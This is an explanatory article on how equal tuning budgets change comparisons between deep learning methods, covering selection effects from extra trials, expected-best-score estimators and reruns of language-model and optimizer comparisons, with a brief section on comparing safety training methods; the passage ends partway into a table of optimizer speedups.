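# Equal-budget reassessments of deep learning methods, and what they imply for comparing safety training methods

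## What it means to compare two methods on an equal tuning budget

Deep learning researchers usually argue for a new method by comparing its score with an older method's. Each score depends on how much work went into finding good settings for that method. An equal-budget reassessment is a rerun of such a comparison in which every method gets the same resources for that work. Since 2017, several groups have published reruns of this and related kinds, and many of the improvements they examined were smaller than originally reported or did not appear at all.

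One clear case is metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a search with one photograph of a bird finds others of the same species. Many papers in this field reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that some of the low scores for the contrastive loss seemed to come from a single 2016 paper with a poor implementation, and that most later authors cited those scores instead of running the loss themselves. With a sound implementation and the same tuning for every loss, the contrastive loss did about as well as most of the newer ones.

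### From a table of scores to a claim

A paper proposing a new method typically supports it with a table of results. One row shows the new method's scores, and the others show the scores of baselines, the older or simpler methods it is supposed to beat. The columns are benchmarks, which are public datasets with an agreed task and scoring rule. If the new method has the highest scores, the researchers claim an improvement. They have considerable freedom in setting up this comparison. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2021) observes that in research on recommender systems (software that suggests films or products), researchers choose the metrics, protocol, datasets and baselines.

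Each number in the table also results from a search for good settings that readers mostly cannot see. Suppose a team wants to test whether dropout improves an image classifier. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its training images. The baseline is the same classifier without dropout. Before training starts, the team must choose the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the network's weights, and the dropout rate, which is the fraction of units to switch off. Settings like these are called hyperparameters, to distinguish them from the weights, which training itself finds.

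The team tries learning rates of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, each with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, for a total of nine training runs. A trial is one training run with one choice of hyperparameters. The search space is the set of hyperparameters that may vary, with their permitted ranges. The tuning budget is the limit the team sets on its search for good hyperparameters for one method, here nine trials.

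The team chooses among the nine combinations by scoring each on a validation set of images not used in training. The best of the nine scores is probably partly due to luck, so the team then measures the winner on a test set that it has kept aside. Each run also depends on random choices of the initial weights, the order of the images and which units dropout switches off. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and the team can rerun the winning combination with several seeds to see how much the score varies when nothing else changes.

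With an equal budget of nine trials, the baseline can try nine different learning rates because it has no dropout rate to tune. That is a finer search than the new method gets. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) faced the same imbalance in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, a study of generative adversarial networks, which produce images by training two networks against each other. They didn't correct for it, because a method with fewer hyperparameters is easier to tune and they considered it fair for the comparison to reflect that, since practitioners would have the same experience.

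The unit of the budget also matters, because an equal number of trials means unequal computation if one method takes twice as long per run. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) measures budgets in trials, not computation time. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) also counts runs, with budgets of 25, 50 and 75 for each of the optimizers it compares (the rules for updating a model's weights during training). Time limits can also be applied unequally. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a comparison of three programs that automate the choice of a model. Two treated the budget as a hard limit on running time, while the authors' own program used it only as a condition for continuing its loop.

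A researcher can give a baseline its full share of trials and still weaken it by choosing too broad a search space. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) tested AdamW, the most common optimizer for language models, with two search spaces, a broad one and a narrow one contained within it. With unlimited trials, the broad space can do no worse than the narrow one. At the budget in the test, however, the narrow space gave markedly better validation results on every task.

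### How a new method gets better treatment

Authors can tune their own method more than the baseline without acting in bad faith. They spend months on their method, and every adjustment amounts to a trial, but they may run the baseline only once, at its default settings. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, describe more extensive tuning of the newer model as "nearly unavoidable during model development". The advantage from this extra tuning can be as large as the gain a paper reports. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested a standard AdamW recipe that several papers on new optimizers had used as their baseline. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. Several of those papers had claimed a twofold speedup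 for the new optimizer.

The new method may also run on a larger network than the methods it is compared with. One widely cited metric-learning paper from 2017 used ResNet50, while the competing methods in its table used the smaller GoogleNet. Musgrave and colleagues measured both networks before any metric learning. On a benchmark of bird photographs, the nearest image was of the right species 48.7% of the time with ResNet50 and 41.1% with GoogleNet, so the new method started with a lead of more than seven points.

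Differences in data processing are harder to spot because they may appear only in the code. Most metric-learning papers describe simply resizing, cropping and flipping the training images, but the released code for some of them uses a more elaborate cropping method that also varies the size and shape of each crop. According to a comment in the code for one 2019 paper, another setting that the paper does not mention adds two points on the bird benchmark.

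Copying a baseline's score from an older paper saves computation, but the score reflects that paper's implementation, network and tuning. It may even come from a different task. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, authors have sometimes copied scores between different versions of a test environment, as Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) note in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*.

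Finally, authors may choose their best run on the test set. According to Musgrave and colleagues, most metric-learning papers had no validation set and instead reported the highest test accuracy from checks made at intervals during training. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured the effect of this practice by training 36,000 models. For each search of 30 trials, it compared the test score of the trial that did best on the test set with that of the trial that did best on the validation set. In 20 of the 24 pairings of network and benchmark in the main results, the average difference was smaller than the ordinary variation from run to run. Rankings barely changed when every method was tuned on the test set. The practice is therefore less harmful than textbooks suggest, as long as everyone does it. A new method tuned on the test set still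 gets an advantage over a baseline that was not, and where gains are often only a few points, a small advantage may be enough to make the new method look better.

### What the different designs can answer

An equal-budget reassessment retunes every method, old and new, with the same tuning budget. It shows which method does best when each has the same chance to find good settings. Lucic and colleagues tried the same number of hyperparameter settings for every network and showed how the results changed as that number grew. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from the COSEAL research network, recommends identical budgets as standard practice. The obstacle is the amount of compute required. Melis and colleagues put the search for a single language model at about 1,500 trials.

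Retuning only the baselines takes less computation than retuning every method. Researchers leave the new method at its published settings and test whether it still beats carefully tuned older methods. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues gave each baseline 50 trials and kept the published settings of the neural methods in all but one case. They argued that this was appropriate because they used the same datasets and evaluation procedures as the original authors. If the baseline wins, the published claim fails, but the result doesn't settle which method is better in general, because nobody knows how much 50 new trials would have improved the new method.

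An equal-settings comparison gives all methods the same hyperparameter values, so it measures the effect of changing one component while everything else stays at those particular values. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, used this design to compare variants of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. Li kept one learning rate throughout and changed only the training objective, and none of the variants scored significantly higher than plain DPO on school-level mathematics problems.

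Holding every hyperparameter constant across two methods is often unfair, because the best values can differ between them. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide to tuning, warns that fixed hyperparameters "create caveats" for any conclusion. It treats the learning rates of two optimizers as different hyperparameters, since the values that work well typically differ by several orders of magnitude. Wen and colleagues found a smaller difference in weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero. The best value was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any single value will handicap at least one of them. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a fair protocol as one that gives each algorithm a comparable opportunity to perform well, whether or not the hyperparameters match.

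Retraining an unchanged method with new seeds shows how large a difference chance alone could produce. Melis and colleagues did this with their best language models and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. Random variation was about 0.4 points on Penn Treebank, a small text dataset, and they concluded that a gap of 1.0 was robust for models trained their way.

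However, repeated runs cannot reveal a badly tuned baseline, because a bad setting stays bad with every seed. Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds in 92% of 731 method-dataset pairs, or 83% after outlying settings were removed. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so seeds matter once the search has been thorough.

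### Three outcomes of a rerun

Suppose the classifier scored 92% with dropout, while the baseline scored 90% at a default learning rate. The team then gives the baseline its nine trials. If the baseline rises to 91%, dropout's gain shrinks to one point. At 92% there is no gain, and at 93% the baseline is better. A practitioner should draw a different conclusion from each result, so it would be misleading to say in all three cases that the improvement "dissolved".

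The reported gains shrank in the optimizer study. Published speedups over AdamW ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, and were occasionally higher. Against a well-tuned AdamW, Wen and colleagues found speedups of at most 1.4 times, falling to about 1.1 times for their largest models, which had 1.2 billion weights. These smaller speedups are still worth having in an expensive training run.

Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any image-generating network they tested consistently beat the original version. This doesn't prove that the methods are equal, because noisy scores or too few runs can hide a real difference. In Li's experiment, the best DPO variant scored 4.1 points above plain DPO. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if only chance were at work, was 0.013. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the stricter 0.0026 that Li used to account for 19 comparisons.

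Melis and colleagues reversed a published ranking of two language model designs by tuning both. On Penn Treebank, the recurrent highway network, then a recent design, had a published perplexity of 65.4 (lower is better), against 69.0 for a somewhat larger version of the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997. After tuning, the newer design reached 62.2 and the LSTM 58.3. On another of their datasets, which tests the prediction of single characters, the two designs tied, so the outcome can differ between benchmarks even within one study.

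### Why the question arises for safety training

A safety training method is a training procedure meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, forget dangerous knowledge, respect constraints or follow human preferences. Papers proposing new ones use the same kind of table to compare them with baselines, and the baselines do not always get fresh tuning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) keeps each baseline at its original training configuration and adds one comparison with a matched amount of training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses default settings for two baselines, except for the strength of the intervention. For one of them, it adjusts that strength until the baseline is about as safe as the other methods. Unlike the image classifier, a safety-trained model also needs more than one score. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so *DualOptim+* (2026) reports how often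 models refuse harmless questions as well as how safe their answers are. Tuning can improve one of these scores at the expense of the other.

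## How extra tuning runs produce an apparent gain

Searching longer for good hyperparameters tends to raise a method's best score, whether or not the method is better than its rival. Elementary probability gives the size of this increase, and therefore of the gain a team could report between two methods that are really the same.

### The best of k trials

Suppose a team picks the hyperparameters for each trial at random from the search space, a procedure called random search. Scores then vary from trial to trial. Let F(x) be the probability that a single trial scores x or less. The best of k trials scores x or less only if all k of them do, and because the trials are independent, the probabilities multiply:

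P(best of k trials ≤ x) = F(x) × F(x) × … × F(x) = F(x)ᵏ

Suppose a single trial has a 10% chance of scoring above 91%. The chance that ten trials all fall short is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a team that runs ten and reports the best has about a 65% chance of reporting a score above 91%. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) derives the formula to compare network designs.

Suppose two identical methods have trial scores that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The expected best score is 90.77% for 10 trials, which is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 91.25% for 100 trials, which is 2.51 above. A team that gives the baseline 10 trials and its own method 100 will therefore report, on average, a gain of almost half a point even though the methods are identical.

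Its method will also usually come out ahead. Each of the 110 trials is equally likely to be the best, and 100 of them belong to the new method, so it wins with probability 100/110, or about 91%. This holds for any distribution of scores, as long as both methods share it and ties are negligible. The first few trials matter most. With normally distributed scores, going from 1 trial to 10 raises the expected best score by 1.54 standard deviations, while going from 10 to 100 adds only another 0.97. A baseline that gets a single run at its default settings is therefore at a particularly large disadvantage.

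Extra trials can also hide the fact that a method is worse. If the baseline's mean is 90.25%, half a standard deviation above the other method's, its best result stays 0.25 points ahead on average whenever both methods get the same number of trials. But if the baseline stops at 10 trials, its expected best is 91.02%, and the worse method's expected best overtakes it at 30 trials. With 100 trials, the worse method wins about three times in four.

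When the methods also differ in how much their scores vary, the ranking can change even though both always get the same number of trials. In the table below, the steady method has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, while the sensitive method has a mean of 89.7% and a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

| Trials for each method | Steady method, expected best | Sensitive method, expected best |
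|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.00% | 89.70% |
| 3 | 90.42% | 90.29% |
| 10 | 90.77% | 90.78% |
| 30 | 91.02% | 91.13% |
| 100 | 91.25% | 91.46% |

The curves cross between 9 and 10 trials. Two honest teams that each gave every method the same budget could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one had a budget of 3 trials per method and the other had 30.

How much of a gain from extra trials is real depends on why the trials' scores differ. If some hyperparameters are truly better, the higher score will hold up on new data, and the only mistake is to credit it to the method. If the scores differ by chance, the best one is partly luck, and a fresh measurement will probably be lower. This upward bias in a score reported because it was the best of several is called the selection effect. It has no general cure, because no unbiased estimator of the best option's true value exists when each option's value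 is known only through noisy measurements (*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, 2013).

### Estimating the curve from trials already run

A team that has run N trials could learn more from them than the single best score. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best score for every budget up to N. The method sorts the recorded scores from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_N, and uses the fraction of recorded scores at or below a given value as a stand-in for F. The share of scores at or below vᵢ is i/N, so the estimated chance that vᵢ is the best of k is (i/N)ᵏ − ((i−1)/N)ᵏ. The estimate is the average of the scores with these weights:

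Expected best of k ≈ Σ vᵢ [(i/N)ᵏ − ((i−1)/N)ᵏ], summed over i = 1 to N

For five recorded scores of 80, 84, 86, 87 and 90 and a budget of two trials, the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the estimate is 87.24. The calculation needs no further training.

Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with a convolutional neural network on sorting film reviews into five grades of sentiment. They ran 50 random trials of each. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and the neural network had the higher one for larger budgets. A conventional table would have shown only that the neural network scored higher.

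Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average for any budget above one trial. It in effect draws k of the recorded scores but can draw the same trial more than once, and a set with repeats has fewer chances to include a high score. Their unbiased alternative averages the best score over every set of k different trials. For the five scores above, it gives 87.7.

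The bias can change a ranking. Tang and colleagues ran simulations based on two real document classifiers, a plain network and an LSTM. With 25 recorded trials, the average estimate at budgets of 20 to 25 trials favoured the plain network, although the LSTM was actually better. They also tested the bootstrap, a common method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the recorded scores. At a budget of 20 trials, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. Lucic and colleagues had used the same kind of interval for their curves of image quality against tuning budget.

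Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that bias is only one source of error. In their simulations, the unbiased formula's estimates varied more from sample to sample, and the original formula's estimates were closer to the truth on average. They then took 100 real trials each of a convolutional network and a simpler classifier, and repeatedly drew between 15 and 30 of them, as if a team could run no more. The unbiased formula picked the worse model more often than the original did. Because this test used the full budget, k = N, where the unbiased formula returns the highest recorded score, the result counts equally against the usual practice of comparing two models' best scores.

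The choice of formula matters less than the number of trials. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) reanalyzed the data on the plain network and the LSTM using two samples of 25 trials. The LSTM eventually overtook the plain network in one sample but never did in the other. Neither formula revealed this problem, and the results differed much less between formulas than between samples.

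Lourie and colleagues instead calculate a range that contains the whole of F with a chosen probability, then raise its limits to the power k to get a band around the whole curve. They tentatively call the evidence for a difference strong if the two methods' bands do not overlap over a substantial part of the curve, and weak if only one band excludes the other method's estimate. Some published gains hold up under this test. With 48 trials per model, Lourie and colleagues found strong evidence that the language model DeBERTaV3 beats its predecessor, DeBERTa, at every budget tested.

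### Choosing the best run on the test set

A separate test set removes the selection effect only if nobody uses it to choose between tuning runs. Fregonara and colleagues studied the effect of tuning on the test set across 36,000 models and found that it rarely changes rankings. They trained eight networks on each of five benchmarks and repeated every 30-trial search 30 times, with a new data split each time.

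On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Fregonara and colleagues found that choosing the best trial on the test set instead of the validation set added between 0.08 and 0.18 points of accuracy. On MRPC, where a model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, it added between 1.0 and 1.6 points. The effect on CIFAR-10 is small largely because the same trial was often best on both the validation and test sets. Choosing on the test set gained nothing in 48% of the CIFAR-10 searches, compared with 13% of the MRPC searches.

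Their table also shows that tuning only one method on the test set can reverse a ranking. With both models tuned on validation data, RoBERTa scored 86.0% on MRPC and a small version of DeBERTaV3 scored 86.2%. If only RoBERTa had been tuned on the test set, it would have led by 87.1% to 86.2%. The study may understate the problem in practice because it covered only single random searches. Researchers usually adjust settings in response to earlier results, and many groups reuse the same public test sets for years.

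*Winning by Peeking*, the August 2026 study of programs that choose a model automatically, reports a comparison of Orcetra with two established programs, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 datasets with a nominal limit of 60 seconds each. Orcetra scored every candidate model on the test set and reported the best score. It also didn't cut off slow candidates at the deadline, so its median time was 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. Orcetra won on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%.

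In the rerun, Orcetra chose its model on validation data, an outside process enforced the deadline, and each program got an equal share of the machine. *Winning by Peeking* found that Orcetra's share of wins on the rerun's 143 datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. FLAML won 28.0% and AutoGluon 27.3%, and neither differed significantly from Orcetra in head-to-head comparisons.

The study isolated the effect of the selection rule by recording what each rule would have reported in the same searches. Moving selection off the test set lowered Orcetra's win rate by 4.8 percentage points on 104 datasets. The paper attributes most of the remaining drop to unequal computation, which seems plausible but less certain because several other things changed between the two runs. In an earlier 30-second comparison, Orcetra and FLAML had almost the same median times, and Orcetra still won on 78.4% of the datasets.

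The same records provide a check on the theory. For K independent candidates of equal quality, the best score should exceed the average by at most roughly σ√(2 ln K), where σ is the random error in one score. This bound came to 1.30 accuracy points, but the measured bias was only 0.27. One reason is that the measurement compares the best test score with that of an already well-chosen model, not with the average. The other is that all candidates are scored on the same test examples, so an unusually easy test set raises every score together and doesn't increase the best score's lead. For the same reason, F(x)ᵏ overstates the role of luck when the trials' random errors are strongly correlated.

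### What should be equal

Two of the programs in that comparison got less computing time under the same nominal budget, so a fair design must specify what it holds equal. Trials are the simplest unit of budget, and the formulas above require them. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, the 2019 benchmark, counts trials for this reason. A check that used time instead supported the same conclusions.

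When trials require different amounts of computation, Lourie and colleagues recommend multiplying the number of trials by the average computation per trial. They applied this to DeBERTaV3, comparing a search that also tuned the number of passes through the training data with one that kept the default of three. After adjusting for computation, they found weak evidence that keeping the default was better.

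Measuring the budget in elapsed time is closer to what a practitioner experiences, and it can change which method does best. Dodge and colleagues compared three ways of representing words in a sentiment classifier. Below about 2 hours of total training, simple fixed word vectors did best. Between about 6 hours and a day, features from an unchanged pretrained language model did best. With 10 days, training the language model further gave better results.

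Results under a time limit also depend on the machine. When *Winning by Peeking*'s regression datasets were run again on a busier computer, Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91 out of 131, although its own scores were identical on 117 of those datasets. The heavier load had mainly hurt the programs that respected the time limit.

A comparison of designs may also need to equalise the number of weights, since a network can perform better just because it is larger, as in the metric-learning comparison of ResNet50 with GoogleNet. Omi and colleagues addressed this partly by including larger networks in the search space for their study of 160,000 training runs. But networks with the same number of weights can take different amounts of computation to train.

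Researchers' effort is the hardest quantity to equalise because most of it goes unrecorded. For *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019), Choi, Shallue and colleagues ran preliminary trials over broad ranges to choose each optimizer's search space, and repeated the process when a choice turned out badly. They published these initial ranges but acknowledged that they couldn't easily quantify the effort, since even their first guesses drew on years of experience with similar models. Their formal budget of 10, 50 or 100 trials, depending on the task, excludes this preliminary work.

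The right unit for measuring the budget depends on what a paper claims. Giving each method the same number of trials on the same network is a reasonable test of whether a new training objective produces better models. A claim that the objective saves money requires equal computation, including the computation spent on tuning.

### How the search space decides a ranking

Even with equal trials, a comparison depends on which hyperparameters may vary. The optimizers known as momentum and Adam show why. Momentum moves a network's weights along a running average of recent gradients, the directions in which the error changes fastest. Adam divides this average by an estimate of the gradients' recent size plus a constant, ε:

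step = learning rate × average gradient / (gradient size + ε)

Adam's constant ε was originally meant to prevent division by zero, and most researchers leave it at 0.00000001. But if ε is very large, the gradient size hardly affects the divisor, and Adam behaves like momentum with a rescaled learning rate. Adam therefore includes momentum as a special case, so with enough tuning it can never do worse than momentum.

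In 2017, Wilson and colleagues nevertheless reported that Adam gave less accurate image classifiers than simpler optimizers. Choi and colleagues reproduced this result when they tuned only the initial learning rate, as the original study had done. When they also tuned ε and the momentum setting, all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, Adam did worse than momentum when they tuned only the learning rate, but better when they tuned all the optimizer settings. Across four tasks, the best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude.

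Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, repeated the 2017 comparison and also found that the gap disappeared once they tuned ε. They point out that a significance test would not have revealed the problem, since the original difference was statistically significant within its own search space. Such a test accounts for random variation between runs, but not for the choice of search space, which isn't random.

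Cooper and colleagues propose a stricter standard. They imagine a demon with a fixed amount of computing time who can choose any permitted search space and seed and delete unfavourable results. A conclusion is safe only if the demon could not have produced the opposite one. They prove that a version of random search can meet this standard, but this guarantees only that conclusions are consistent within the time limit, not that they identify the better method. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) presents the same framework and adds that an efficient defence will depend on the task. It advises researchers to state how they chose their search ranges.

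Search spaces can also differ in difficulty even when researchers build them by the same rule. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* chose search ranges to cover settings that had worked before for each optimizer. The good settings for Nesterov and heavy-ball momentum, two older optimizers, were far apart, so their ranges also contained many bad combinations, which made random search harder. Another optimizer, NadamW, did best overall when one of its momentum settings could vary, but only about as well as AdamW when that setting stayed at its default.

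### Whether ease of tuning counts in a method's favour

These results do not settle the disagreement over what an optimizer comparison should reward. Suppose one method works very well within a narrow range of learning rates and poorly elsewhere, while another works well at almost any learning rate. The first wins with an unlimited tuning budget, but the second probably wins with five trials.

*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* argues that the second method deserves credit, because most users lack the resources for a long search. It defines an optimizer as an update rule and a probability distribution over its hyperparameters, so advice on where to search is part of the method. For each optimizer, the study ran a broad search, kept the settings that came within 20% of the best result on each task, and fitted one distribution to them for use on all tasks.

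On nine tasks, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to give the best result at every budget. Variants of stochastic gradient descent were about 20% worse at small budgets and 10% worse at large ones. Tuning all of Adam's settings did worse than tuning only the learning rate at small budgets, but came within 2 to 3% of it at the largest budgets.

Choi and colleagues took the opposite approach and asked what each optimizer can do when a careful practitioner tunes everything. They argued that realistic budgets are enough to reach that level of performance. In many cases, fewer than 20 trials in the final search spaces gave results similar to those of the full search. The objection in the benchmark paper is that Choi and colleagues had already fitted those spaces to each task, so the 20 trials relied on knowledge that a user facing a new problem would lack.

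This objection is sound, but the benchmark also had an advantage, because it fitted its distributions largely on the tasks it later used for scoring and did not count that work in the budget. Both studies conclude that a flexible optimizer catches up as tuning increases, but they differ on how much a typical user already knows, which surely varies between a company training its tenth language model and a scientist with an unfamiliar dataset. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* chose the scientist's situation and looked for optimizers that work well without prior knowledge of good settings.

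Ease of tuning can also change over time. *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies* (2020) used results from more than a thousand tasks to learn an ordered list of settings to try, which found good settings much faster than random search. A list like this makes a difficult method easier to use without changing the method. Older baselines may have an unfair advantage because researchers have had years to learn which settings work. A paper can reasonably count ease of tuning as a practical merit, as long as it reports it separately from the best attainable score. A curve of expected score against tuning budget shows both.

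### When a rerun finds no difference

A rerun can find no significant difference without ruling out one large enough to matter, as the Orcetra rerun shows. Excluding ties, Orcetra beat FLAML on 73 datasets and lost on 62 (p = 0.39). *Winning by Peeking* correctly describes the three systems as statistically indistinguishable, and the rerun removes the evidence for Orcetra's large lead. But the usual 95% confidence interval for Orcetra's win rate against FLAML is about 46% to 62%, so a true win rate of 60% would still fit the data.

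To show that two methods are equivalent, a team has to state a margin, the largest difference it would regard as unimportant, and show that the plausible range of differences lies entirely inside it. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the team sets a margin of 0.25 points. With five seeds per method, the 95% interval extends about 0.73 points either side of the observed difference, which is too wide to establish equivalence. Even if the observed difference were zero, the team would need about 32 seeds per method. The number of seeds needed rises with the square of the standard deviation, so showing equivalence takes especially many seeds in reinforcement learning, where scores often vary widely between them.

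Repeating only the final training run also leaves out part of the uncertainty, because another search might have chosen different hyperparameters. A team claiming that two methods are equal after tuning should therefore repeat the search as well. Fregonara and colleagues ran the search 30 times for each network, training 900 models per network on each benchmark. They describe 30 as the recommended minimum for a paired comparison, but their estimates of how often one selection rule beat the other still had wide intervals.

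The team should set the margin for calling two methods equivalent before seeing the results, and base it on the intended use. A difference of 0.25 points may not matter to someone choosing a photo classifier. In an expensive training run, even a 10% saving matters, so a study that can only rule out differences above 20% would not show that two optimizers are interchangeable.

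## Language models: architectures, optimizers and adapters after equal tuning

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Researchers try to improve these models by redesigning the network, changing the optimizer that trains it, or finding better ways to adapt a trained model to a new task. Researchers have also rerun published comparisons for all three approaches, with differing results.

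### Three recurrent networks

In 2017 the leading language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry forward a set of numbers, called the state, that summarises the text so far. Melis and colleagues compared three designs. The LSTM uses gates, learned values between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to add. The recurrent highway network, from 2016, passes its state through several processing steps for every word. The NAS cell, also from 2016, came from an automated search through thousands of candidate designs for ones that performed well on Penn Treebank.

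The measure was perplexity, which depends on the probability p that the model gave to each word that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1/60 would have a perplexity of 60, as if it were guessing among 60 equally likely words.

On Penn Treebank and a second collection of text, Wikitext-2, Melis and colleagues gave every network a total of either 10 million or 24 million weights. On a third dataset, Enwik8, the totals were 27 million and 46 million. They tuned the learning rate, the weight decay, several dropout rates, and the split of weights between the recurrent part and the table that represents the vocabulary. Google's tuning program Vizier chose the trials. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and tries the settings where that model predicts the largest improvement. For a four-layer LSTM, the search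 of about 1,500 trials was far cheaper than a grid with five values for each of the six main hyperparameters, which would have needed 15,625. (The paper gives a figure of nearly 8,000, apparently because it computes 6⁵ instead of 5⁶.)

The table shows test perplexities for networks with 24 million weights, beside published scores for networks with 22 to 28 million.

| Network | Penn Treebank, published | Penn Treebank, retuned | Wikitext-2, published | Wikitext-2, retuned |
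|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 87.7 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | none listed | 75.6 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 | none listed | 69.8 |

On Penn Treebank, retuning moved the LSTM from last place to first. Even with 10 million weights, it reached a perplexity of 59.6, better than the 62.4 previously reported for the NAS cell with 54 million. The LSTM won by a wider margin on Wikitext-2, which is about twice as large and had no published ranking of the three architectures.

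Earlier Wikitext-2 results came from models tuned for Penn Treebank. Melis and colleagues measured how much this worsened results. A one-layer LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3 on Wikitext-2 with its Penn Treebank settings and 65.9 with settings tuned for Wikitext-2. This difference of more than 10 points is larger than any gap between the retuned designs.

Enwik8 tests character prediction, scored in bits per character (lower is better). With 46 million weights, the LSTM and the highway network both scored 1.30 and the NAS cell 1.33. The original highway network paper had reported 1.27 at the same size, after roughly ten times as many passes through the data. The three networks therefore nearly tied before they had finished improving.

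When Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with new seeds, perplexity varied by about 0.5 points on Wikitext-2 and 0.4 on Penn Treebank. Fixing the seed removed little of this variation, because GPUs add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding errors. The tuner's winning runs were about one standard deviation better on validation data than the average rerun, so the selection effect was modest. On both word-level datasets, the LSTM's lead over the highway network is several times the 1.0-point gap that Melis and colleagues considered robust.

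### Did the rerun favour the LSTM?

The LSTM's lead over the NAS cell on Penn Treebank is less secure. At 24 million weights, Melis and colleagues tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers, but only one depth for each of the other designs. With a single layer, the LSTM scored 59.5 and the NAS cell 59.7, a difference well within the noise. Most of the LSTM's 1.4-point lead in the table therefore comes from trying more depths. Its lead on Wikitext-2 does not depend on the extra depths, because the one-layer LSTM was already 3.9 points ahead.

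Melis and colleagues' code, training schedule and types of dropout may have suited LSTMs better than highway networks. They could not rule this out, but thought it more likely that the published highway network was already well tuned, which would explain why it gained only 3.2 points from retuning while the LSTM gained 10.7. Their own highway network was not badly trained, since a version with 10 million weights (63.5) beat the published one with 24 million. But their setup could still have helped the LSTM more. Their highway network also used five processing steps per word, while the published version used ten. A different type of dropout improved their network's score to 61.0, still 2.7 points behind the LSTM.

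Work by other groups makes the LSTM's score more credible. Stephen Merity and colleagues independently developed the AWD-LSTM, an LSTM with improved regularisation, and reached 57.3 on Penn Treebank with 24 million weights and 65.8 on Wikitext-2 with 33 million. Earlier, in *LSTM* (2016), Greff, Srivastava and colleagues had compared the standard LSTM with eight variants, each with one component changed. They ran a separate random search for every variant on speech recognition, handwriting recognition and predicting notes in Bach chorales. After 5,400 runs, which took about 15 years of processor time, no variant was significantly better than the standard design.

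The evidence is therefore strong that the newer networks' published lead came from unequal tuning, but weaker that the LSTM is the best of the three. Melis and colleagues called the designs closely matched. Transformers, which process all the words of a training passage in parallel, later displaced all three. A rerun ranks only the methods it includes, so a well-tuned old method may still lose to one that nobody has tested yet.

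### Claimed and measured optimizer speedups

By 2025 many papers had proposed replacements for the AdamW optimizer. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten of these optimizers. Three (NadamW, Mars and Cautious) modify AdamW to make its updates less noisy. Lion and Adam-mini save memory. Sophia estimates the curvature of the loss. Muon, Soap, Kron and Scion are matrix-based: they adjust the gradient of a whole weight matrix at once instead of rescaling each entry separately.

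Wen and colleagues started each optimizer close to the settings in its original paper. They varied one hyperparameter at a time over a grid, adopted a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no single change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of training data, and for six more they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale. Every optimizer got the same stopping rule, though not necessarily the same number of trials. This search can miss improvements that require changing two hyperparameters together.

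They measured speed in tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. They fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of data, then used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss. If AdamW would need 13 billion tokens to reach a loss that Muon reaches with 10 billion, Muon's speedup is 1.3.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup over AdamW | Measured, models up to 520 million weights |
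|---|---|---|
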